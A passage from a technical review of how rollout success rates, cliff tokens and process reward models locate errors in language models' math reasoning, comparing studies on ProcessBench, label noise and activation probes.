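Ko and colleagues also gave the models up to 64 attempts per trace. When the models continued from before the cliff token, every trace led to at least one correct answer, and the researchers conclude that the problems are solvable once the token is gone. But the way they chose the traces almost guarantees this result. A success rate must be at least 0.18 to fall by that much, and even a prefix with a true success rate of 0.1 yields at least one correct answer in 64 attempts 99.9% of the time.

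Of the 358 traces with a cliff token, 116 (32.4%) still ended with the correct answer. The share was higher for larger models, and Ko and colleagues suggest that these may be better at correcting themselves. But the overall figure can be explained without any recovery after the cliff, because a cliff token usually reduces the chance of success without eliminating it. Restarts from just after the first cliff succeeded 37% of the time, so about the same share of the original traces should have ended correctly.

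Cliff tokens are a better place to restart than critical tokens. Ko and colleagues compared the two on wrong traces, counting a trace as a failure if it had no token of the relevant kind. Restarting before the first cliff token did better in 18 of 19 combinations of model and problem set. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the success rate was 43% with cliff tokens and 12% with critical tokens. This is expected because the success rate has often been low for a while by the time a trace reaches its critical token.

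### Falls where the model had no choice

Ko and colleagues divide cliff tokens into three types according to how the model chose them. "Sampled-off" cliffs were not the model's first choice. "Uncertain" cliffs were the first choice, but the model might well have written something else. "Deterministic" cliffs were the first choice with a probability above 99%, and they make up 47.9% of the cliff tokens in Qwen3-8B's traces.

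The sampling settings listed in Ko and colleagues' appendix imply that the deterministic cliffs are not real drops in value. At each point, the software kept only the most likely tokens, just enough to cover 80% to 95% of the total probability, depending on the model. A token with a probability above 99% covers that share alone, so the model had to write it. Every rollout from just before such a token therefore begins with that token, so the prefixes before and after it have the same true value. The true drop is exactly zero, while the general bound allows a drop of up to 0.01.

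Restarting before a deterministic cliff is the same experiment as restarting after it, because the model will write the same token again. All 207 deterministic cliffs in the study are therefore due to chance, unless some technical difference affected the rollouts. Ko and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

Chance could plausibly have produced Qwen3-8B's 46 deterministic cliffs. At the earlier rate of three chance falls per 1,000 unchanged tokens, that would take about 15,000 near-certain tokens with values near 0.5, and a single AIME trace could run to 8,192 tokens.

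Chance should also produce false cliffs at the other tokens. The method used earlier to estimate the total for two of the models gives these figures for all seven:

| Model | Cliff tokens | Deterministic cliffs | Estimated false cliffs of all types | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 46 | 67 | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 32 | 43 | 60% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 124 | 37 | 58 | 46% |
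| Gemma-3-4B | 84 | 38 | 49 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 28 | 42 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 16 | 22 | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 111 | 10 | 13 | 12% |
| All models | 709 | 207 | 294 | 41% |

The estimate is rough, since false cliffs may be more or less common at near-certain tokens than elsewhere.

Even so, it suggests another explanation for a trend that Ko and colleagues report. Within a model family, deterministic cliffs make up a larger share of all cliffs in larger models. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models fail less by accident and more by firm tendency. By the estimate above, Qwen3-8B has about 29 real cliffs and Qwen3-0.6B about 66, so the deterministic share is higher in the larger model mainly because real cliffs are rarer. Among the Llama models, the number of false cliffs rises with size instead, because a weak model's success rate is often close to zero,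 which leaves no room for a false drop.

In another test, Ko and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the text leading up to each of Qwen3-8B's 46 deterministic cliffs. The smaller model's first choice matched the larger model's token in 44 cases, and the researchers infer that the whole family shares a bias. However, near-certain tokens are often ones that any competent model would write, such as the end of a half-written word, so agreement on them isn't evidence of a shared weakness.

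An attempt to reduce the computation also suggests that some cliffs are false. When Ko and colleagues compared success rates only every four tokens, they found just 41% of the cliff tokens. They explain that the success rate can recover before the next measurement. If real recoveries were the main reason, measuring every 32 tokens should have missed far more, but it still found 34%. An estimate that is low by chance, by contrast, usually returns to normal at the next token. Some of the missed cliffs may still be real, because a drop that barely passes the threshold in one comparison can easily fall short in another.

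A stricter threshold would remove most of the false cliffs. If the base were raised from 0.1 to 0.2, less than 0.01% of unchanged tokens would pass by chance, and 202 of the 709 cliff tokens would remain. Ko and colleagues rejected this setting because it missed many tokens that clearly led to failure. Someone who plans to read every flagged passage may reasonably accept missing some of these tokens in exchange for fewer false cliffs.

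The best evidence that many cliff tokens are real comes from the sampled-off cliffs, where the sampled token wasn't the model's first choice. Tokens other than the first choice make up only 3% to 5% of the text but 18% to 62% of the cliff tokens. This fits the theory that large drops can happen only at choices that are unusual for the model. When Ko and colleagues replaced each of Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off cliffs with the model's first choice, the success rate rose in 15 cases.

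### Training on single tokens

Ko and colleagues also used cliff tokens to train three of the models. They adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one text over another, so that each pair of texts differed in a single token. The rejected token was the cliff token, and the preferred one was an alternative that did not cause a sharp fall. The pairs came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and the table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each model then solved:

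| Model | Before training | Trained on deterministic cliffs | Trained on uncertain cliffs | Trained on sampled-off cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.5 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

Training on uncertain cliffs used about 15,000 to 21,000 tokens per model. It worked better than ordinary DPO on whole solutions, which used 2 to 3 million tokens and reached 83.2%, 40.8% and 63.0%. Even with the smaller training set, the method still takes a great deal of compute because it has to find the cliff tokens first.

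The deterministic cliffs helped least, but they were also the smallest group. Ko and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of changing a near-certain choice. When they gave each type of cliff the same number of training tokens, the differences on GSM8K shrank to 1.3 percentage points or less, and Llama-3.2-1B did best with the deterministic cliffs.

Training on deterministic cliffs improved the two smaller models by 2.2 points, although the drops at those tokens were almost certainly due to chance. It lowered the probability of such tokens by only 0.06 percentage points at most. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than discouraging mistakes at the located tokens. Training on randomly chosen tokens, with alternatives selected in the same way, would show how much the choice of tokens matters.

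### Whether the token is an error

If restarts from just before a token succeed more often than restarts from just after it, the token lowered the chance of success. The token isn't necessarily false, because a valid but less promising choice would give the same result. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* states that pivotal tokens "often are not actual mistakes" and gives the example of an equation with fractions. Multiplying both sides by each denominator separately is as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model is more likely to reach the right answer if it cross-multiplies.

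Bachmann and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Qwen2.5-7B has to find a minimum in a problem about a box. The model applies a standard inequality, which is valid but gives a bound too loose to settle the question, and the success rate drops sharply. The model then stops using the inequality, finds that two of the unknowns must be equal, and recovers. Other drops do involve errors. In one solution by a Llama model, the success rate dips when the model fails to account for 17 being odd, an error it later corrects.

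Apart from the AIME example described earlier, Ko and colleagues do not report how often cliff tokens and errors coincide.

Lin and colleagues did make this comparison for critical tokens, using errors that people had marked in the same 200 wrong traces:

| Position of the critical token | GSM8K (100 traces) | MATH (100 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| At the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| Before it | 33 | 56 |
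| After it | 32 | 31 |

Critical tokens can come after the error because the model may keep some chance of correcting itself for a while. Those before the error are more surprising, because rollouts had already stopped succeeding before the model wrote the mistake. The model may have been almost certain to make that mistake from there, as with the habitual errors discussed earlier. It may also have chosen an approach that it could not carry out, or made an earlier error that the annotators did not mark.

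Agreement was higher for calculation errors, where 43% of the critical tokens in GSM8K and 20% in MATH were at the marked error. All these figures require an exact match, so a critical token one word away from the error counts as a miss. Agreement would probably be higher if the critical token only had to be in the same step as the error.

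## Process reward models tested on errors marked by people

Lin and colleagues checked critical tokens against marked errors in 200 traces. Other researchers have compared value estimates with human marking on thousands of solutions, but mostly through process reward models (PRMs) trained on rollout labels. This evidence is indirect because a PRM can average out some of the random error in its training labels and can also add its own mistakes.

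### What ProcessBench contains

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections of competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues generated the solutions with twelve Qwen and Llama models, then had another model divide each one into paragraphs, with each paragraph a complete logical step. The solutions have five to nine steps on average.

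The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination for the task. They still hesitated over competition problems, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators marked each solution. If they disagreed about the earliest error, more joined, up to a total of five, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of the solutions.

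| Problem set | Solutions | Correct answers with a flawed step | Flawed solutions on which the first three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 3.5% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 32.2% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 51.8% | 47.8% |

The last column covers only the solutions that stayed in the benchmark, so agreement on all flawed solutions must have been lower. When a solution had no error, the first three annotators agreed at least 80% of the time in every set. Experts evidently find it harder to locate an error than to confirm that a solution is correct. Because the benchmark leaves out the most disputed cases, it probably makes locating errors look easier than it is.

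Half the solutions in each set reach the correct answer, but 521 of these contain an error, almost a quarter of the 2,221 flawed solutions. The value of such a solution ends at 1, so a method based on value can find the error only if the value fell at the error and recovered later.

To get credit for a flawed solution, a model must name the exact step that the annotators chose. For a sound solution, it must report no error. If $A_e$ is the accuracy on flawed solutions and $A_c$ the accuracy on sound ones, the score is their harmonic mean:

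$$F_1 = \frac{2A_eA_c}{A_e+A_c}.$$

A model scores zero if it always reports an error or never does. With accuracies of 53.1% and 95.3%, the score is 68.2, below the ordinary average of 74.2. The overall score is the mean of the scores on the four problem sets.

### From scores to a location

A PRM scores every step, so locating a mistake requires a rule for picking a step from the scores. Zheng and colleagues pick the first step that the PRM classifies as wrong, in practice the first one with a score below a cutoff. For PRMs without a built-in cutoff, they chose the cutoff that worked best on GSM8K and applied it to all four sets.

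This rule depends on how low the score is, not on how far it has fallen. The equivalent in chess would be to blame the first move that leaves the player's Win% below 50. If the player started at a disadvantage, this method would blame their first move, however good it was, and it would miss a fall from 95 to 55.

On a hard problem, a correct solution might have values of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 after its first three steps. With a cutoff of 0.5, the rule marks the first step as the first error, even though the value never falls. ProcessBench results therefore measure how well the level of a PRM's score identifies the first invalid step. Selecting the step with the largest drop could give a different answer from the same scores.

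### Labels from rollouts, a judge and people

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different kinds of labels. For the rollout labels, they ran eight rollouts after each step of 860,000 solutions and counted a step as correct if any rollout succeeded. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, produced a second set of labels by judging each step of the same solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, a collection of marked solutions to MATH problems. The researchers also trained a model on the older Math-Shepherd rollout labels.

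| Training labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The judge's labels did better than the new rollout labels by 6.4 points, and this is the cleanest comparison because both sets label the same solutions. The human labels belong to different solutions, so part of their 16-point lead over rollouts could come from the data rather than the labels. But their lead on the two hardest sets is more impressive because there were far fewer human labels and they covered only MATH problems.

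On those sets, the model trained on the new rollout labels both missed errors and reported false ones. It found the exact error in 12.7% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions and reported an error in 58.7% of the sound ones. The model trained on human labels found the exact error in 35.7% of the flawed solutions and reported an error in 12.7% of the sound ones.

A model that had learned value instead of correctness would be expected to make these false reports. If a correct prefix has a value below about 0.08, all eight rollouts fail more than half the time, and the step then gets a bad label.

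This can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on Math-Shepherd labels failed in the opposite way. It flagged an error in 5% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found only 4% of the errors in the flawed ones.

Rollout labels did best on GSM8K, where they scored 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. A capable completer will nearly always solve a grade-school problem from a correct prefix, so eight failed completions strongly suggest a mistake. Flawed steps also rarely lead to correct answers on GSM8K. A low success rate is therefore good evidence of an error there, but these conditions don't hold for competition problems.

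### When the step and the answer disagree

Rollout labels go wrong in two ways: a rollout can succeed after a wrong step or fail after a correct one.

The 521 flawed solutions with correct answers test the first problem directly. The model trained on Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 19 of them, while the same base model trained on human labels located it in 174 (counts calculated from the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report).

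*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each problem, with scores out of 100 from a PRM trained on rollout labels. A model has to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. It correctly divides by 3 and 7, then treats the remaining 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. The score falls only from 90.1 to 88.9 at this error, but from 86.7 to 61.5 two steps later, when the model correctly adds 3 and 481.

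In the other solution, a model has to subtract 212 from 2121 in base 3. It correctly converts 212 to 23 in base 10, but the score falls from 90.8 to 40.3 before recovering and ending at 91.3. With a cutoff of 50, the PRM misses the real error in the first solution and flags a correct step in the second. Choosing the step with the largest fall would not help, because that step is a valid calculation in both solutions.

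Zhang and colleagues examined which step PRMs scored lowest in solutions by a Qwen model. Four publicly available PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, each gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of the solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were to some extent judging the answer instead of the reasoning.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge placed its first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A model trained on this smaller set clearly beat one trained on all the rollout labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels.

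The filter works because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose each finds the right location in 60% of solutions and otherwise picks one of five wrong locations at random, independently of the other. They agree on the right location in 36% of cases and on the same wrong one in 3.2%. About 39% of the solutions therefore pass the filter, and 92% of those have the right label. In practice, the methods' errors are less independent, since the judge may also miss a false claim that doesn't affect the rollouts.

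Zhang and colleagues then filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million and trained two final PRMs. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 78.3. The judge that had helped to label the data scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors itself, lower than even the smaller PRM. This suggests that rollouts add information the judge lacks, although training on so many solutions may also have helped.

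The researchers also compared the exact success rate with the hard label. Before filtering, they performed about equally. After filtering, the hard label was clearly better, even though it discards the difference between one success in eight and eight in eight. Requiring more than one success before counting a step as correct made the results worse. A stricter requirement labels more of the correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

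### How often rollout labels are wrong

Xie and colleagues compared rollout labels with human labels on the PRM800K test set. They used seven Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to complete the solutions. Depending on the model, the rollout labels agreed with the human labels on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps.

Larger completers did not produce clearly better labels. The general Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters reached 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1%, while the smaller models trained for mathematics reached 64.6% to 66.5%. A better completer fails less often after a correct step but also reaches the right answer more often after a wrong one, and the two effects can cancel out.

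To label fewer wrong steps as correct, Xie and colleagues had a language model check whether each successful rollout explicitly corrected the step in question. If it did, the rollout no longer counted as a success for that step. This raised agreement with the human labels from 66.5% to 69.3% for the completer they used to make their training data.

They then trained a PRM on the corrected labels. Where its score differed from a label by more than a set threshold, they replaced the label with the score, then trained the PRM again. They repeated this with lower and lower thresholds. The average F1 was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the repeated training. The accuracies in the same table imply a middle figure of about 47, but the improvement is large either way.

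A 3-percentage-point gain in label accuracy can make such a large difference because the correction removes a systematic error that a PRM would otherwise learn. Small improvements per step also compound when a model has to locate an error exactly. A PRM that judges each step correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets all seven steps of a solution right 48% of the time. At 95% per step, it gets all seven right 70% of the time.

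*SCAN* reduces the noise without a judge. It takes flawed solutions only from problems that the completer usually solves, where a failed rollout is more informative. For steps shortly before the estimated error, it also divides the success rate by the completer's success rate on the bare problem:

$$\text{label}_t = \min\left(\frac{\hat{V}_t}{\hat{V}_0},\,1\right).$$

If the completer solves the problem 80% of the time from the start and 60% of the time after a step, the label for that step is 0.75. This is the fraction of the starting value that remains, so the label does not penalize a step for the problem's difficulty.

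*SCAN*'s PRM, trained on 197,000 solutions, averaged 59.1, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. Its advantage came from the easier problems. It scored 80.9 against 68.2 on GSM8K, but 45.9 against 50.7 on OlympiadBench. On OlympiadBench, it also reported an error in 52% of the solutions that had none. Choosing problems that the completer can solve makes the labels cleaner, but the resulting PRM still has trouble with harder problems.

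### Labels from the change in value

Most rollout labels depend on the level of the success rate. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, tested whether labels based on its change work better, which is the closest of these experiments to the chess method. They divided solutions into logically complete chunks and ran 16 rollouts after each. They then labelled the same data by three rules:

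- The level rule is the hard label, so one successful rollout is enough for a chunk to count as good.
- The ratio rule counts it as good if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, exceeds a cutoff.
- The combined rule adds a multiple of the change in value to the success rate and counts the chunk as good if the total is positive. The change is calculated for the best of several attempts.

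In the invented trace about multiples of 4 and 6, the success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.15 at step 4. The level rule would normally count this step as good. The ratio rule would count it as bad at a cutoff of 0.8, because the ratio is 0.25. Both rules would accept the false claim at step 2, where the ratio is 0.90.

Xiong and colleagues trained two kinds of model on these labels. The first classifies each chunk directly. The second writes out an analysis of the chunk before giving its verdict, and learns by reinforcement learning to match the labels. The average F1 scores on ProcessBench were:

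| Model | Level | Ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 27.2 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Reasoning judge, 1.5 billion | 36.1 | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| Classifier, 7 billion | 38.9 | 35.7 | 39.7 |
| Reasoning judge, 7 billion | 53.8 | 60.5 | 61.9 |

For the larger reasoning judge, using the change in value improved the score by 6.7 or 8.1 points. The smaller judge showed no clear difference, and the ratio rule lowered both classifiers' scores by about 3 points. Change-based labels can therefore help a model find the first invalid step, but only one of the four models gained much from them.

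One possible reason is that the judge is instructed to check whether the new chunk contains an error, and a label that marks a harmful chunk fits that task better than one that marks a hopeless position. The larger judge may also be good enough at mathematics to find the error behind the label, while a classifier learns from the label alone. When Xiong and colleagues removed the written analysis from the 7-billion-parameter judge but kept the reinforcement learning, its score with ratio labels fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

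The gain is more striking because ratio labels are so noisy. When the true value stays at 0.5 and each side has 16 rollouts, chance alone produces a ratio of 0.8 or less 28% of the time. At that cutoff, the rule labelled 43.5% of the chunks in one of the training sets as bad, or about three in a solution of seven chunks. Most of these can't be the first error. The judge must have learned something more accurate than the labels, probably because their random mistakes partly cancelled out over many examples.

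### Training without success rates

Several PRMs from 2026 avoid rollouts. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses neither marked steps nor known answers. It inserts a plus sign after each step before a proposed error and a minus sign after the error. The probabilities a language model assigns to these signs indicate how plausible that location is. Scoring several solutions together makes the judgments more reliable, and the PRM is trained to choose the locations with the highest scores.

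Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a PRM only on whether the final answer is right. The PRM estimates the probability of an error in each prefix, and a weighted average of these estimates is trained to predict whether the answer is wrong. The highest estimates get the most weight, on the principle that one bad step spoils a solution. When the researchers used only the highest estimate, the PRM learned to signal errors only at the last step, which is enough to tell whether the answer is wrong.

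The third method also uses only final answers. *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payoff. Each player receives the average change in the payoff when that player joins, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. If reasoning steps can come only in the order the model wrote them, there is only one order to consider, so a step's share is its change in value, which connects the method to value drops.

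Bao and colleagues prove this result but decide against using it, because it requires an accurate value for every prefix. They instead train a model to predict success from a numerical representation of the whole solution. They change this representation gradually from blank to complete and credit each step with its contribution to the change in the prediction. They add a second score, based on how often similar steps appear in successful solutions.

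| PRM | Information used for training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gadetsky and colleagues | solutions without known answers | 48.4 |
| Jia and colleagues | correctness of final answers | 40.2 |
| Bao and colleagues | correctness of final answers | 60.0 |

All three scored at least as high as the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with rollout labels, and Bao and colleagues' PRM also beat the 56.5 from human labels. But the comparisons are not controlled. Gadetsky and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model, twice the size of Zhang and colleagues', and Jia and colleagues chose one setting based on its results on ProcessBench's MATH problems.

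Jia and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, in which four rollout-based methods had average scores between 27.8 and 38.1. *SCAN*'method, one of the four, scored 29.1 there and 59.1 in its own study. This difference suggests that the choice of solutions and completers matters at least as much as how the labels are cleaned.

In a further test, Jia and colleagues replaced the correctness of the final answer with a human label for whether the solution contained any error. At its best setting, their method then came close to a PRM trained on human labels for every step. Labels for individual steps added little once the training data reliably identified which solutions contained an error. The problem with using final answers may therefore be largely that they are poor evidence of sound reasoning, more than that they don't show where an error is.

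A PRM that locates errors badly can still be useful for choosing between solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten PRMs, including their own, each pick one of eight solutions by a Qwen model. The PRMs picked a correct solution between 60.0% and 60.8% of the time, averaged over three problem sets. Two of them, with 60.0% and 60.6%, have ProcessBench scores of 26.6 and 73.5. In Zhang and colleagues' version of this test, a PRM trained on rollout labels did slightly better than one trained on human labels, at 65.9% against 64.9%. Choosing well in these tests requires predicting which solutions have the right answer, and rollout success rates estimate the chance of reaching the right answer.

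### Judges that read the steps

A language model can also look for the error without being trained as a PRM. In late 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested this by asking general models to name the first wrong step. GPT-4o averaged 61.9, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini 87.9. o1-mini scored higher than any PRM discussed here, including Zhang and colleagues' largest. All three models are now two years old, and language models have since become much better at mathematics, so these scores do not indicate what current models can do.

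The judges also had the practical advantage of not needing the correct answer. But a judge has to understand the solution, and weaker models did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 as a judge, although the same model reached 56.5 after training on human labels.

High scores on ProcessBench may not carry over to long traces. Xiong and colleagues observe that splitting the output of most open reasoning models at blank lines gives more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. Because of the cost, they did not test such traces. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, independent of the others, it will report a false error in about 8% of correct solutions with eight steps and about 78% of those with 150.

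Long traces also contain errors that the model later corrects, so the first invalid step may have nothing to do with the final answer. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for this by estimating whether the reasoning still contains an uncorrected error. If $g_{t-1}$ is the probability that it is sound before step $t$, the probability afterwards is

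$$g_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,g_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(1-g_{t-1}),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning and $\beta_t$ the chance that it repairs an existing one. For example, a step with $\alpha_t = 0.9$ and $\beta_t = 0$ lowers the probability from 0.95 to about 0.10. A later step with $\alpha_t = 0.05$ and $\beta_t = 0.8$ raises it again to 0.81.

The resulting curve can fall and recover like a value curve, but it is meant to track how sound the reasoning is instead of the chance of success. Training the PRM to do this is difficult because the annotators of PRM800K stopped at the first error, so their labels contain no examples of a repair. Gan and colleagues therefore add solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is correct. The PRM has to learn from these what a repair looks like, although a correct answer does not guarantee that the model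 repaired its error.

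## Learned value curves and rules for picking a step

Tests of process reward models usually apply a cutoff to each step's score. Gan and colleagues, for instance, take the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. One can just as easily look for the largest fall in a learned curve, as chess software does. A learned curve takes far less compute than rollouts because a model can score every step in one pass.

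Training such a model doesn't require rollouts either, because it can learn to predict from every prefix of a trace whether the trace's final answer is right. Subhnil and colleagues prove that the best such predictor gives the average value of the prefixes it can't distinguish. If 60% of the traces with those prefixes end correctly, it predicts 0.6.

### The largest fall after an inserted error

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested the largest-fall rule on single tokens. They trained a classifier to tell good solutions from bad ones. The good ones were worked solutions to the training problems and a model's own attempts that reached the same answer. The bad ones were attempts that reached a different answer and worked solutions in which the researchers had inserted errors.

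For the test, they took correct solutions to GSM8K problems and changed one operator or one number in each, leaving the final answer alone. They then picked the token where the classifier's score fell most from the token before. A coarser classifier gave one score for each block of 15 tokens. The table shows how often the largest fall was close to the inserted error, with the chance rate in brackets:

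| Model used as classifier | Within 1 token | Within 7 tokens | Within 7 tokens, coarser classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (11.4%) | 54.9% (31.3%) | 65.5% (52.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% (12.1%) | 80.6% (33.1%) | 86.1% (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (11.7%) | 70.3% (31.8%) | 78.9% (52.9%) |

The rule beat chance in every case. The paper's headline figure is 86.1%, but guessing would have succeeded 56% of the time. The results within one token are better evidence because guesses rarely come that close.

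The classifier's score is the logarithm of the odds that the solution is good, so the largest drop in score may not be the largest drop in probability. On this scale, a drop in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 is slightly larger than a drop from 0.9 to 0.5. Centipawns similarly exaggerate changes in nearly decided positions. The logarithmic scale may have helped in this test, because one error in an otherwise sound solution might only slightly lower a probability near 1.

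### Inserted errors and natural ones

The test was favourable in several ways. The classifier's training had included the same kinds of error, swapped operators and slightly altered numbers. Every test solution contained exactly one inserted error. The model had also not made these errors itself. An error that the model makes habitually barely lowers the value, so a natural error can be harder to see on the curve than an inserted one.

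Fanconi and colleagues also show a solution with a natural error, in which the score falls sharply at the step "12 - 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic is right, so the classifier seems to have detected that the step doesn't fit the problem. But they present such cases only as examples and give no hit rate for natural errors.

Evidence from a related task suggests the rate could be much lower. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models on four-digit multiplications and 4×4 Sudokus. They inserted errors into a fifth of the training solutions and followed each one with an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then gave the models solutions that stopped just after an error and checked whether the models admitted it in the next step. Some of these errors were inserted, and others were made by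 a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

A Gemma model recognised 83% of the inserted multiplication errors but only 20% of the natural ones. On Sudoku, a Qwen model recognised 94% of the inserted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, the Qwen model recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40% of them.

The inserted errors were fairly realistic. For each of 100 solutions with a natural multiplication error, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 inserted errors at the same point. These included an exact copy of the natural error for 95% to 99% of the solutions, depending on the model. They conclude that the models had learned to correct inserted errors but not the errors the models tended to make in particular contexts. A model probably makes a natural error when it rates the wrong step as correct, and it still rates the step that way afterwards.

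These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and had to write a correction instead of scoring steps. The hit rates that Fanconi and colleagues report might therefore fall less on natural errors, but they are still best read as an upper limit.

### When a failed trace becomes unrecoverable

Subhnil and colleagues studied natural failures. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote 144,000 solutions to about 36,000 hard math problems. The researchers then ran rollouts from about 60% of the steps in each wrong solution, usually eight per step.

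To find the unrecoverable step, they calculate a running maximum, the highest value at a given step or any later one:

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}.$$

This number cannot rise as the trace goes on. The unrecoverable step is the first step at which it is 0.1 or less, which is the step right after the last prefix with a value above 0.1.

The two models' wrong traces divide as follows:

| Type of wrong trace | Success rate | 4B model | 8B model |
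|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | never above 0.1 | 56% | 53% |
| Becomes unrecoverable partway | above 0.1 at first or later, then stays at or below it | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | still above 0.1 at the last prefix tested | 5% | 9% |

These shares depend on how the researchers ran the rollouts. They capped each rollout at 4,096 tokens, although the original solutions could run to about 16,000. If the model usually needs 8,000 tokens to solve a problem, rollouts from the bare problem may all reach the cap before finishing, and the problem will seem beyond the model's ability.

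Traces that become unrecoverable usually do so late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Some of this lateness could come from the method, because rollouts from later prefixes have less text left to generate and are more likely to finish within the limit.

Chance can also make the measured step too late. With eight rollouts, a single success gives a rate of 0.125, which is above the threshold. If the true value after a fatal mistake is 0.03, eight rollouts will include at least one success 22% of the time, and the rollouts from five such prefixes will include at least one 70% of the time. Each of these successes moves the measured step past the true one. The researchers reduced this problem by retesting some prefixes, many of them near the located step, with 16 rollouts, where one success is not enough to exceed the threshold.

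### Predicting the step from internal activations

Subhnil and colleagues tried to find the unrecoverable step without rollouts by using probes. A probe is a small model that reads the internal activations of a larger one, here the Qwen3 model as it processes the trace. They compared each probe with a rule that uses only the length of the trace. For a trace of $L$ steps, the length rule picks step

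$$t = \mathrm{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big),$$

where the fraction $f$ is the one that works best on other problems. If $f$ is 0.7, the rule picks step 14 in every trace of 21 steps.

A prediction counted as a hit if it was within two steps of the unrecoverable step. This is a generous allowance, because a window of five steps contains at least 2,000 tokens, or about three pages. The table gives the results for probes that used only the activations:

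| Probe | Trained to predict | How it picks a step | Hits | Hits by the length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B | the unrecoverable step | most probable step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Value probe, 4B | success rates | running maximum | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final-label probe, 4B | whether the final answer is right | largest fall | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Value probe, 8B | success rates | running maximum | 42.9% | 50.3% |

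The pointer probe scored slightly below the length rule, which ignores the content of the trace, in all ten training runs. In the five runs behind the table's figure, the probe was 0.6 percentage points worse on average, with a 95% interval from 2.6 points worse to 1.4 points better. In the other five, which weighted one part of the training differently, it was 1.7 points worse on average. All ten runs used the same test traces, so their results are not independent.

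The final-label probe comes closest to the chess method, and it did worst. But the task was to find the unrecoverable step, which often isn't the one with the largest fall, even when the values are exact. If the value goes from 0.90 to 0.30 and then to 0.05, the largest fall comes one step before the trace becomes unrecoverable. When both probes also received statistics about the model's next-token predictions, the final-label probe reached 34.2% and the value probe 34.0%, so training on rollouts gave no clear advantage.

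The value probe's individual predictions were poor too. Their average absolute error was 0.123 at 4B, while predicting zero at every step gave 0.104. This comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because absolute error favours predicting the median over the mean. For example, if the success rate is 0 at four prefixes in five and 0.5 at the other, predicting the mean of 0.1 everywhere gives an error of 0.16, while predicting zero gives 0.10.

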